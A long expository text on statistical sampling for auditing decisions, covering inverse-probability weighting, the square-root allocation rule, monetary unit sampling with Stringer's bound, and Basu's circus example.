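To estimate the variance from the sample, the auditor divides each term in the first sum by $\pi_i$ and each term in the double sum by $\pi_{ij}$. The estimate is unbiased if every pair of decisions has some chance of appearing together. Taking every 500th decision from a list, after a random start, doesn't meet that condition. Every decision has a one in 500 chance of selection, so the estimated error rate is unbiased, but two neighbours on the list can never enter the same sample, so the auditor has no unbiased estimate of the variance. Even when all the joint probabilities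 are positive, computing them may be impossible in practice, as Strief and Meeden observe in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, so statisticians often use approximations.

### Independent selection or a fixed sample size

The easiest way to give each decision its own chance is Poisson sampling. For each decision, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the decision if the number is below $\pi_i$. Since the selections are independent, $\pi_{ij}=\pi_i\pi_j$ and the double sum disappears. The variance and its unbiased estimate become

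$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i^2, \qquad \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat Y)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2}\,y_i^2 .$$

The drawback is that the sample size varies by chance. An auditor who aims for 2,000 reviews will usually get between about 1,910 and 2,090. If the computer selects 2,060 cases and reviewers have time for only 2,000, the auditor can drop 60 at random and adjust the weights. Dropping the 60 slowest cases instead would lower the chance of review for slow cases by an unknown amount.

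Clémençon and colleagues call the random sample size the major drawback of Poisson sampling because it adds to the variability of the estimate, and they report that practitioners often prefer a fixed size. Fixing the size while keeping unequal chances is hard. The handbook chapter *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (2009) counts more than 50 algorithms for unequal-probability sampling. Repeating Poisson sampling until the sample has the right size changes the chances. Suppose one decision has a chance of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the auditor redraws until the sample contains exactly one of them. Each draw selects only the first with probability $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and only the second with probability $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. Among the samples the auditor keeps, the chances are therefore 0.94 and 0.06, so weights based on 0.8 and 0.2 would be wrong.

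*Probability Sampling Designs* (Tillé and Wilhelm, 2016) notes that Jaroslav Hájek had pointed out this shift by 1981, and that Chen, Dempster and Liu showed in 1994 how to choose the starting probabilities so that the final ones match the intended ones. This method, called conditional Poisson sampling, is the most random design possible for a given sample size and given chances of selection. In an audit with 2,000 reviews and small chances throughout, the shift is negligible anyway.

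Fixing the sample size barely changes precision when counting rare errors. In the running example with equal chances, the standard error is 0.180 percentage points whether or not the size is fixed. A fixed size mainly helps reviewers plan their time, although it can also allow finer control over the sample's makeup. *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) studies fixed-size samples that keep each unit's prescribed chance of selection and also match the population on other known characteristics. The comparison must use the population weighted by the inclusion probabilities, because a sample that deliberately favours some units should not resemble the unweighted population.

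### Decisions with no chance of review

If reviewers take the 2,000 decisions with the highest scores, the other 998,000 have an inclusion probability of zero. Because the reviewed decisions are certain to be picked, each of the 400 or so errors among them has a weight of one, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the error rate is 0.04% instead of 0.65%.

No set of weights can correct for reviewing only the highest-scoring decisions. Two months could have the same 2,000 highest-scoring decisions, with all the other decisions right in one month and wrong in the other. Reviewers who checked only those 2,000 would reach the same verdicts in both months, so any formula based on the verdicts would give the same estimate, although the true error rates would be 0.04% and 99.84%. Reviewing the top 4,000 or the top 40,000 would narrow that range without solving the problem. A statistical model could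 extend the pattern of errors from the reviewed decisions to the rest, but the estimate would then depend on the model, and no review would test the model on the unreviewed decisions.

Zero chances can also enter a plan by accident. If the auditor uses a formula to turn scores into chances, a score that the system rounds to 0.00 becomes a zero chance. A rule that excludes payments below some amount gives those payments a zero chance too. Tiny chances meet the proof's requirement, but they produce enormous weights.

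### The square-root rule

Suppose that decision $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being wrong and that the auditor can afford $n$ reviews on average. Under Poisson sampling, the expected variance of the estimated error count is

$$\sum_{i}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,p_i = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} - \sum_i p_i .$$

The auditor cannot change $\sum_i p_i$, so the task is to make $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$ as small as possible while the $\pi_i$ add up to $n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the best allocation among strata, settles it:

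$$\left(\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}\right)\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right) \ge \left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2, \qquad\text{with equality when}\quad \pi_i = \frac{n\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}} .$$

The best chance of review is proportional to the square root of the probability of error, as it was for strata with rare errors. If the target is the money or other stake lost to wrong decisions, each error counts $v_i$ instead of one. The sum to minimise is then $\sum_i v_i^2 p_i/\pi_i$, and the best chance is proportional to $v_i\sqrt{p_i}$. The stake is not under the square root because its size is known and it is squared in the variance, while the probability of error appears there only to the first power. If the formula gives a probability above one, Tillé and Wilhelm set it to one and recalculate the others with what remains of the budget.

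Setting chances in proportion to the risk itself gives an auditor no more precision than ignoring the score, as long as no probability reaches the limit of one. If $\pi_i = n p_i/\sum_j p_j$, then each term $p_i/\pi_i$ equals $\sum_j p_j/n$, and the sum is $N\sum_j p_j/n$. Equal chances of $n/N$ give the same sum.

The table applies each plan to the running example, using each band's error rate as the score. The last column shows the standard error if the score turns out not to predict errors and every band has the same error rate of 0.65%.

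| Chance of review | Low | Middle | High | Expected errors found | Standard error (points) | If the score is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 13 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Proportional to square root of risk | 1,335 | 517 | 148 | 48 | 0.135 | 0.201 |
| Proportional to risk | 554 | 831 | 615 | 149 | 0.180 | 0.309 |
| Highest 2,000 scores only | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 | no valid estimate | no valid estimate |

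Setting each decision's chance of review in proportion to its risk finds three times as many errors as the square-root rule, but it samples few decisions from the low band. Reviewers would find about one error there on average, and each would count as 1,625 wrong decisions, or 0.16 points on the estimated error rate. Whether they find none, one or two depends on chance. The square-root rule samples more than twice as many low-band decisions and gives almost the same precision as Neyman allocation, which had a standard error of 0.133 points.

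If the risk score is worthless, this method does less harm than making the chances of review proportional to risk, but it is still worse than equal chances, as is Neyman allocation. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) give the same warning about sampling based on a model's inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

The physicist William Press found the same sum in a model of airport security. A screener looks for one culprit among $N$ people, knows each person's probability $p_i$ of being the culprit, and keeps no record of whom earlier checks have cleared. If each check picks person $i$ with probability $q_i$, finding the culprit takes $\sum_i p_i/q_i$ checks on average. Press's *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* shows that this number is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to the square root of $p_i$. Making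 $q_i$ proportional to $p_i$ itself does no better than picking people uniformly, because the checks keep returning to the same innocent people. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would be screened three times as often.

Press shows that a screener who keeps a record of past checks should work from the highest probability to the lowest. Auditors can keep such a record, so those who only want to catch errors don't need to follow the square-root rule.

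Neyman's formula uses a decision's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, where the rule above has $\sqrt{p_i}$. The two differ most for decisions that are very likely to be wrong. If the score puts the chance of error at 99%, Neyman's formula gives the case very little chance of review, because its outcome is nearly certain. But under Poisson sampling, a plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate still jumps depending on whether the case enters the sample. An estimate that starts from the predicted outcome and uses reviews only to correct it avoids those jumps. For such estimates, *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) cites the rule that the chance of obtaining a label should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between prediction and truth. When the prediction is $p_i$ itself, this gives Neyman's $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

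### Six decisions by hand

The table shows six payment decisions, A to F, with a budget of two reviews on average. The square roots of their error probabilities add up to 1.6, so each decision's inclusion probability is the square root of its error probability multiplied by $2/1.6 = 1.25$. The last two columns show the same calculation for money, with $v_i\sqrt{p_i}$ in place of $\sqrt{p_i}$.

| Decision | Chance of being wrong | Square root | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Payment | Inclusion probability for money |
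|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 | £400 | 0.5 |
| B | 1% | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 | £100 | 0.125 |
| C | 4% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 | £100 | 0.25 |
| D | 4% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 | £200 | 0.5 |
| E | 16% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | £50 | 0.25 |
| F | 36% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.33 | £50 | 0.375 |

Suppose that C and F are in fact wrong, so the true count is 2. Under Poisson sampling, the estimate depends only on which of these two enter the sample:

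- neither, with probability $0.75\times0.25 = 0.1875$, for an estimate of 0;
- C alone, with probability $0.25\times0.25 = 0.0625$, for an estimate of 4;
- F alone, with probability $0.75\times0.75 = 0.5625$, for an estimate of 1.33;
- both, with probability $0.25\times0.75 = 0.1875$, for an estimate of 5.33.

The average is $0 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 2$, so the plan is unbiased, even though no single sample gives the right answer and one estimate, 5.33 errors among six decisions, is plainly too high. The variance is $(1-0.25)/0.25 + (1-0.75)/0.75 = 3.33$, and 90% of it comes from C, the error in the safer-looking decision.

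Reviewing the two highest scores, E and F, would always give an estimate of 1, even if A, B, C and D were all wrong.

Before anyone knows which decisions are wrong, the expected variance is 0.66 under the square-root rule and 1.24 if every decision has a one in three chance of review. Chances proportional to risk would give F a chance of 1.16, which is impossible. If F is always reviewed and the other review is drawn from A to E with chances proportional to their risks, the expected variance is 1.04.

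When the target is money, decision A's chance of review rises the most, from 0.125 to 0.5, because A carries £400 of the £900 total, even though it is as safe as B. F's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.375 because an error there would cost only £50.

### Dividing one weighted total by another

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of an error rate divides an estimated number of errors by a known number of decisions. A ratio estimator divides one estimated total by another:

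$$\hat R = \frac{\hat Y}{\hat X} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S} x_i/\pi_i} .$$

If $x_i=1$ for every decision, the lower total is the sum of the weights, which estimates $N$, and the formula is the Hájek estimator. Although the auditor already knows $N$, estimating it can cancel some of the random sampling error. If a Poisson sample happens to be larger than expected, both totals are usually too high, and the ratio moves less than either.

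Both totals are unbiased, but their ratio is slightly biased. Because $\hat R\hat X=\hat Y$, the average of $\hat R\hat X$ is $Y = RX$, where $R$ is the true ratio and $X$ the true lower total. The covariance of $\hat R$ and $\hat X$ is therefore $RX - \mathrm{E}(\hat R)\,X$, which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{E}(\hat R)-R = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R,\hat X)}{X}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|\text{bias}|}{\operatorname{SE}(\hat R)} \le \frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat X)}{X} .$$

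The argument comes from Hartley and Ross (1954), which *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure* (2023) also cites for a bound on the Hájek estimator's bias. Under the square-root rule in the running example, the estimated number of decisions has a standard error of 2.5%, so the Hájek estimate's bias is at most 2.5% of that estimate's standard error. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) adapts a result of Cochran's to show that, under Poisson sampling, this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the expected sample size. The standard error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that size, so the bias hardly matters in large samples.

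For the variance, statisticians replace the ratio with a straight-line approximation:

$$\hat R - R = \frac{\hat Y - R\hat X}{\hat X} \approx \frac{1}{X}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad e_i = y_i - R x_i .$$

The right-hand side is a Horvitz–Thompson total of the residuals $e_i$, divided by a constant, so the earlier variance formulas apply with $e_i$ in place of $y_i$. Under Poisson sampling,

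$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{1}{X^2}\sum_{i}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,e_i^2 .$$

The auditor estimates this by substituting $\hat R$ and $\hat X$ for the unknown values and multiplying each term in the sample by another $1/\pi_i$. The University of Helsinki credits the basic method to Keyfitz (1957) and Tepping (1968) and notes that most survey software uses it for ratios.

*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) applies the same formula inside a language model. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. To save memory, the method discards some of these results at random with known probabilities, reweights the rest, and estimates the resulting error from the linearised variance.

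The Hájek estimator often has the lower variance, but not always. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, derive large-sample variances that make the comparison simple. With $c_i=(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$, the Horvitz–Thompson variance depends on $\sum_i c_i y_i^2$ and the Hájek variance on $\sum_i c_i (y_i-R)^2$. Expanding the square shows that Hájek wins when

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i y_i}{\sum_i c_i} > \frac{R}{2},$$

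that is, when the error rate, averaged with most weight on the decisions least likely to be reviewed, is more than half the overall rate. A good risk score makes errors rare among exactly those decisions. In the running example, the square-root rule gives a weighted average of 0.29%, just below half of 0.65%, so Horvitz–Thompson wins by a margin too small to notice.

The result reverses if the auditor estimates the share of right decisions from the same sample. The Hájek estimate still has a standard error of 0.135 points, but the direct Horvitz–Thompson estimate's is 2.5 points. Nearly every review now adds a large weight to the total, so the estimate varies with the number of reviews that fall in the low band. Subtracting the estimated error rate from one avoids the problem. *Optimally Leveraging Density and Locality to Support LIMIT Queries* (2016), which estimates totals and averages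 from parts of a database, uses the ratio estimator as the remedy when the quantity of interest is poorly related to the inclusion probabilities.

Khan and Ugander illustrate the danger with ten units that each have the value 1. One unit has a one in 100,000 chance of selection, and each of the others has a one in two chance. A sample of four ordinary units gives a Horvitz–Thompson average of 0.8. If the sample also includes the rare unit, the estimate rises to about 10,000. Debabrata Basu made this kind of failure famous in 1971. The Hájek estimate is 1 for both samples.

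Khan and Ugander also propose choosing the divisor from the data, which can put it between the known and estimated population sizes or outside that range. In large samples, the variance of their estimator is never higher than that of either standard estimator. Zhao shows that the Hájek estimator and several later ones work by cancelling part of the randomness in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and derives corrections that cancel more. When errors are rare and the score is good, little randomness is left to cancel. In the running example, the best choice of divisor would reduce the variance of the estimated error rate by about 0.3%.

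### The share of eligible people refused

For some rates the auditor has no choice, because nobody knows the denominator. Suppose that the million decisions are about applications for a rarely granted payment. The 10,000 decisions in the high band are approvals, and the low and middle bands contain the 990,000 refusals. A full review would show the following:

| | Eligible | Not eligible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
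| Approved | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 4,500 | 985,500 | 990,000 |
| All | 12,500 | 987,500 | 1,000,000 |

The overall error rate is still 0.65%, and only 0.45% of refusals are wrong, but the system refuses 4,500 of the 12,500 eligible applicants. This false-negative rate of 36% may be the most important figure for applicants. The false-positive rate, the share of ineligible applicants whom the system approves, is 2,000 in 987,500, or 0.2%.

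Reviewing only refusals can show how many eligible people the system turned away, but not how many it approved. If all 10,000 approvals were right, the false-negative rate would be 31%, and if none were, it would be 100%. Reviewing only approvals reveals nothing about the 4,500 eligible people who were refused. An organisation that checks only refusals, perhaps because applicants appeal against them, can report what share of its refusals are wrong, but that figure is much lower than the false-negative rate and measures something different.

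With reviews of both, the ratio estimator gives the answer. Set $y_i=1$ for an eligible applicant whom the system refused and $x_i=1$ for any eligible applicant. In the earlier stratified sample, reviewers found 3 errors among 1,350 low-band decisions, 15 among 516 in the middle band and 27 among 134 in the high band. The first two results imply about 2,000 and 2,616 eligible people refused. In the high band, the 107 correct approvals imply 7,985 eligible people approved. The estimate is

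$$\hat R = \frac{2{,}000+2{,}616}{2{,}000+2{,}616+7{,}985} \approx 36.6\% .$$

For this allocation the linearised standard error is 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 50%. With equal chances of review, the standard error would have been 9.6 points. An interval calculated from either standard error is rough, because the estimate is based on 18 wrongly refused applicants. The estimate's bias is at most about 0.7 points.

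The residuals also show where more reviews would help. They are $1-R=0.64$ for an eligible person refused, $-R=-0.36$ for an eligible person approved, and zero for everyone else. Applying Neyman's formula to them assigns 1,391 reviews to the low band, 531 to the middle band and 78 to the approvals. Estimating the false-negative rate therefore requires reviewing some approvals, but these take up less than 4% of the budget. The denominator of the false-positive rate also includes refusals, though here their exact error rate barely affects the result. With 2,000 wrong approvals, the false-positive rate would be between 0.20% and 0.21% whether none or 5% of the refusals were wrong.

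## Sampling by the dollar in financial auditing, from the 1960s

Financial auditors check whether the amounts in a company's books are right. One account, such as the money that customers owe, can hold thousands of items. In the 1960s, some auditors began to sample the dollars in the account instead of the items. A $5,000 invoice contains fifty times as many dollars as a $100 invoice, so it has fifty times the chance of review. Auditors call this monetary unit sampling, or dollar-unit sampling. It is probability-proportional-to-size sampling, where an item's size is its book value, or recorded amount.

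Van Heerden published a version of the method in 1961, but American accountants were slow to learn of it. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer, of a forerunner of Deloitte, developed another version with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and described it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. Anderson and Teitlebaum explained the method to practising accountants in a 1973 magazine article. By 1988 all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used it to some degree, according to a survey cited in Horgan's *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods* (1998).

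### Why the usual estimates failed

Most items in most accounts are correct. In a 1981 study of 55 sets of customer accounts, the median error rate was 2.4%, even though the accounting firm had supplied sets with many errors. At that rate, a random sample of 100 items contains two or three errors.

An auditor can ignore the book values and estimate an account's total by multiplying the average correct value in the sample by the number of items, but this works poorly because the values are so uneven. In one ledger that Horgan studied, half of the 3,711 customers owed £239 or less and the largest debt was £28,000. When Neter and Loebbecke tested the method in 1975 on populations built from real audits, samples of 100 gave typical errors of 18% to 36% of the account's total. Stringer also objected that two samples with no errors would give different estimates, although an auditor should draw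 the same conclusion from both.

Estimating the average error instead removes most of that variation, but it makes the confidence interval unreliable. If 1% of items are wrong, 37% of samples of 100 will contain no errors, so both the estimate and its standard error will be zero. In 1987, Frost and Tamura calculated how often the interval fails when all the errors are overstatements, meaning that the book value is too high. With samples of 100 items and a 1% error rate, the true total exceeded the upper end of the usual 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With samples of 800, it still did so 14.4% of the time.

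In Neter and Loebbecke's tests, the usual intervals also performed badly when items were selected by the dollar. Auditors therefore needed a different upper bound as well as a different way of choosing items.

### From a running total to a projection

The auditor lists the items with a running total of their book values and divides the grand total by the number of selections to get the sampling interval. The auditor then picks a random dollar in the first interval and selects further dollars one interval apart. Reviewers check each entire item that contains a selected dollar.

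The National Academies use a made-up account of five items, worth $2,000 on paper:

| Item | Book value | Position in running total | Overstatement | Tainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 1–300 | $30 | 10% |
| B | $800 | 301–1,100 | $40 | 5% |
| C | $600 | 1,101–1,700 | $60 | 10% |
| D | $200 | 1,701–1,900 | $50 | 25% |
| E | $100 | 1,901–2,000 | $100 | 100% |

The tainting of an item is the fraction of its book value that is wrong. If $b_i$ is the book value, $a_i$ the correct value and $I$ the sampling interval, the tainting and the projected misstatement are

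$$t_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{b_i}, \qquad \hat D = I\sum_{i\in S} t_i .$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again. An item's inclusion probability is $b_i/I$, and dividing its error, $b_i t_i$, by that probability leaves $I t_i$.

With two selections from the five items, the interval is $1,000. A random start at dollar 250 selects dollars 250 and 1,250, which belong to A and C. The projection is then $1,000 × (0.10 + 0.10) = $200. The average projection over all 1,000 possible starts equals the true overstatement of $280, but one start in ten selects B and E and gives a projection of $1,050.

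An item larger than the sampling interval is certain to be selected. Auditors usually set such items aside, check all of them and add their actual errors to the error projected for the remaining items.

Selecting dollars at a fixed interval can produce a misleading sample if errors recur at regular distances along the list. Cell sampling avoids most of that risk by picking a dollar at random within each interval. Sieve sampling gives each item a random number between zero and the interval, and selects the item if that number is no larger than the item's book value. It doesn't require a running total, but it is a form of Poisson sampling, so the number of reviews varies. In Horgan's simulations, the number of reviews ranged from 74 to 129 for a target of 100.

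In Horgan's smaller ledger, sampling 26 dollars at a fixed interval could be as precise as picking 100 dollars independently. But that ledger had only 586 accounts, so independent picks often landed on the same account twice.

### An upper bound when few errors turn up

If reviewers make 100 selections from an account with a book value of $10 million, the sampling interval is $100,000. They find one error, a $2,000 invoice that should have been $1,000. The invoice's tainting is 50%, so the projected misstatement is 50% of the interval, or $50,000. This is the same as counting the $1,000 error 50 times, because the invoice had a one in 50 chance of selection.

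The usual method also gives a standard error of $50,000, so the auditor would be 95% confident that the misstatement is below about $132,000. If the sample had contained no errors, that limit would have been zero.

Stringer's bound starts from the upper limit for a sample with no errors. If 100 selections are all clean, the $3/n$ rule for a stratum with no errors gives a 95% upper limit of 3.00% on $p$, the share of dollars that are wrong. As long as no item is overstated by more than its whole book value, the upper limit on the misstatement is 3% of $10 million, or $300,000.

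One wholly wrong dollar would raise the limit on $p$ from 3.00% to 4.74%. For a partial error, Stringer multiplied this increase by the tainting. In general, with $m$ errors, total book value $B$ and $p_j$ for the 95% upper limit on the error rate after $j$ errors, the bound is

$$B\left[p_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-p_{j-1})\,t_{(j)}\right],$$

where $t_{(1)}$ is the largest tainting, $t_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on. At 95% confidence the increases shrink as $j$ rises, so this order gives the highest bound. For the example,

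$$\$10{,}000{,}000\times\left[0.02996+0.5\times(0.04744-0.02996)\right]\approx \$387{,}000 .$$

These limits use the Poisson approximation, which is common in practice; exact binomial limits give about $380,000. More than three quarters of the bound would remain even if the sample were clean, meaning it contained no misstatements. For a clean sample to rule out misstatements above 1% of book value, the auditor must make 300 selections instead of 100.

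The calculation assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes a method that lets the auditor stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough.

### How far the bound overshoots

Simulation studies have repeatedly found that Stringer's bound is safe but often much too high. In *Modifications of the Stringer-Bound*, Lucassen, Moors and van Batenburg (1995) drew 1,500 samples of each size from populations based on two real ledgers. In all 23 cases they report, the nominal 95% bound exceeded the true misstatement more than 97% of the time. In one population, where the true misstatement was 1.18% of book value, the average bound was 3.88% with 150 selections and 2.79% with 300. In another, where the true misstatement was 14.14%, the overshoot was proportionately smaller, with average bounds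 of 20.13% and 18.22%.

Horgan's results follow the same pattern for Stringer's bound and two others. At the lowest error rate in one ledger, the bounds averaged at least seven times the true misstatement. A bound this high can lead an auditor to reject acceptable accounts, which means more sampling or a dispute with the client.

Nobody has proved that the bound always reaches its stated confidence. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, report that it does in large samples at confidence levels of 50% or more. It can fall short at lower levels, which auditors rarely need. The evidence that it performs well at 95% with ordinary sample sizes therefore comes from simulations, whose populations may not resemble the one being audited.

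Pap and van Zuijlen recommend a simpler method that has been proven valid for every sample size, provided the selections are independent. For each selected dollar, the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the dollar as wholly wrong if the number is no larger than the tainting, and as right otherwise. The auditor then applies the ordinary limit for a yes-or-no error rate. In the example, the dollar with 50% tainting is equally likely to be counted as wrong or right, so the bound is equally likely to be $474,000 or $300,000. The average is $387,000, the same as Stringer's bound, but an auditor may find it awkward to explain why a random number decided whether the accounts passed.

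Auditors can get a tighter upper bound on error by assuming more. For a sample of 100 items with no errors, Stringer's bound is 2.95% of book value with exact limits. A Bayesian bound by Cox and Snell, which combines the sample with the auditor's prior expectations, gives 1.18% if those expectations are an error rate of about 10% and an average tainting of 40%. Most of that reduction comes from expecting errors to be partial. An organisation with years of reviewed payments might defend such an expectation, but one that has just replaced its decision system could not.

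### Errors that sampling by the dollar misses

Suppose a $1,000 invoice is recorded as $10. With an interval of $100,000, it has a one in 10,000 chance of being selected. If it is selected, its $990 error projects to an understatement of $9.9 million, almost the whole value of the account. Stringer's bound does not allow for such cases, because it assumes that every error is an overstatement no larger than the book value. An item recorded at zero has no chance of being selected.

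Whether this matters depends on the account. According to the National Academies, errors in customer debts are mostly overstatements, errors in inventory are overstatements about as often as understatements, and errors in purchases and in money owed to suppliers tend to be understatements.

Auditors cannot find items missing from a list by sampling that list, however they choose the sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, tells them to sample from a source that would contain the missing items. To look for unrecorded debts to suppliers, for example, they can sample later cash payments and check whether the debts those payments settled were in the books.

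Sampling by the dollar also works poorly when the size of an error has little to do with the size of the item. In the example, a $50 mistake in a $100 invoice projects to $50,000, while the same mistake in a $10,000 invoice projects to $500. The evidence on real accounts is mixed. Larger customer debts were more likely to be wrong, which favours dollar sampling, but the average size of an error was not clearly related to book value.

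### What auditing standards allow

The PCAOB accepts both statistical and nonstatistical sampling and lists probability-proportional-to-size selection among the random methods. It requires auditors to project the errors they find in a sample to the population it came from, but it does not prescribe Stringer's bound or any other. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 changes only the paragraph on risks unrelated to sampling, such as a reviewer failing to recognise an error. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, has an appendix on stratification and value-weighted selection. The British version, issued by the audit regulator, the FRC, reserves the term "statistical" for plans that both select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the results.

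For audits of European Union regional and social spending, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) offers two standard statistical methods, monetary unit sampling and simple random sampling. In monetary unit sampling, auditors must check every item above the sampling interval. They put zero and negative items in a separate population, for which they calculate no error rate.

The regulation bases its margin of error on the normal distribution, the approach that failed for rare errors in the accounting studies. For the $10 million example at 90% confidence, this method gives an upper limit of about $114,000, or 1.1% of book value. Stringer's bound at the same confidence is about $310,000, or 3.1%. The regulation's threshold for a material error is at most 2%, so the two methods would lead to opposite conclusions. The difference shrinks when errors are more common.

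### Decisions with an amount at stake

Automated payments, refunds and invoice approvals have recorded amounts, so auditors can sample them by the pound or dollar with little change to the method. The average tainting per pound is an impact-weighted error rate. It counts only the wrong part of each payment, as DWP does for overpaid benefits.

In the running example, suppose that 900,000 of the million decisions pay £50 and the other 100,000 pay £550, for a total of £100 million. With 2,000 selections the interval is £50,000, and reviewers see about 900 small payments and 1,100 large ones. If 0.65% of payments of each size are wholly wrong, the standard errors in percentage points are:

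| Plan | Impact-weighted error rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Chances proportional to amount | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Wrongful refusals are a harder problem because a refused claim appears in the records as a payment of £0. In the earlier example of a million applications, the system approved 10,000 and wrongly refused 4,500 eligible people. If each application was for £500, sampling by the pound paid would select only approvals for the 2,000 reviews. The reviews would find about 400 of the 2,000 wrongful approvals but none of the wrongful refusals, which cost applicants £2.25 million.

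Election auditors borrowed the idea of tainting from accountants but measure size differently. In *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), the chance of checking a batch of ballots is proportional to the largest error the batch could contain, and the batch's taint is its actual error divided by that maximum. If this measure is applied to automated decisions on claims, the largest possible error for a refused claim is the amount claimed. For an approved claim, it is the amount paid or the amount held back, whichever is larger. Auditors should still report overpayments and underpayments separately, since money paid to the wrong people does not compensate those who were wrongly refused.

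This gives every refusal a chance of review, but it does not direct reviews towards likely errors. All the applications in the example are for £500, so each has the same one-in-500 chance, and reviewers would expect to find nine wrongful refusals and four wrongful approvals. The amount is also only a rough measure of harm. Losing a £50 emergency payment may hurt someone far more than a £500 overpayment hurts the organisation.

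### Multiplying the amount by a predicted risk

Auditors can combine an item's book value with a risk score. In 2025 researchers tested selecting items in proportion to their book value multiplied by a predicted probability of error. They trained a model on audits of European Union funds from 2015/2016 onwards, built an artificial population from the final year, 2021/2022, and drew 5,000 samples with each method.

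For the regional development and cohesion funds, the average projected error was 3.45% with monetary unit sampling and 3.44% with the risk scores, but the risk scores reduced the margin of error from 1.88 to 1.48 percentage points. For the social fund, the projections were 1.35% and 1.32%, and the margin fell from 0.61 to 0.44 points. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, auditors using the risk scores could have matched the precision of monetary unit sampling with about 38% fewer reviews for the regional development and cohesion funds and 48% fewer for the social fund.

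These are large savings, and the simplest theory does not predict them. That theory assumes that the predicted probabilities are right, that every error wipes out the whole amount, and that no item's chance of selection reaches one. Under those assumptions, selecting items in proportion to amount times risk is no more precise than using the amount alone, for the same reason that chances proportional to risk do no better than equal chances when counting errors. The improvement must therefore come from something else in the data. Perhaps the riskier items also had larger taintings, or the model's scores varied less than the true probabilities and so acted more like the square roots of those probabilities.

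If amounts in the running example are unrelated to risk and every wrong payment is wrong by its full amount, multiplying the amount by the square root of the risk would reduce the standard error of the impact-weighted rate from 0.180 to 0.135 points. Multiplying by the risk itself would leave it at 0.180. An organisation with a few years of reviewed decisions could compare the two plans on its own records before choosing one.

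## Very small chances of selection and how to guard against them, from 1971

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased as long as every decision has some chance of review, even one in a billion. Basu (1971) used a story, the circus example, to show that this guarantee can be of little use.

A circus owner needs the total weight of his 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Records from three years ago show that an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a hand-picked elephant cannot give an unbiased estimate. They agree to choose at random, with a chance of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49. They draw Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is only 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest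 elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs the same. The true total is then 50 times the weight of one elephant, but the estimate is 1.01 times that weight 99% of the time and 4,900 times that weight 1% of the time. The average is $0.99 \times 1.01 + 0.01 \times 4{,}900 = 50$, so the estimate is unbiased, yet it is far from the true total for every possible sample.

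### Replies to Basu

The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek replied that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is more useful as part of a ratio, as Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount. If $a_i$ is a known quantity that is roughly proportional to $y_i$, such as an elephant's old weight, Hájek's estimate is

$$\hat Y = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)\frac{\sum_{i\in S} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S} a_i/\pi_i} .$$

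With one elephant in the sample, its chance of selection cancels out of the estimate. If the old records put Sambo at the average weight, the estimate is 50 times his present weight, as the owner wanted. If Jumbo weighed twice the average three years ago, drawing him gives 25 times his present weight, which is also reasonable.

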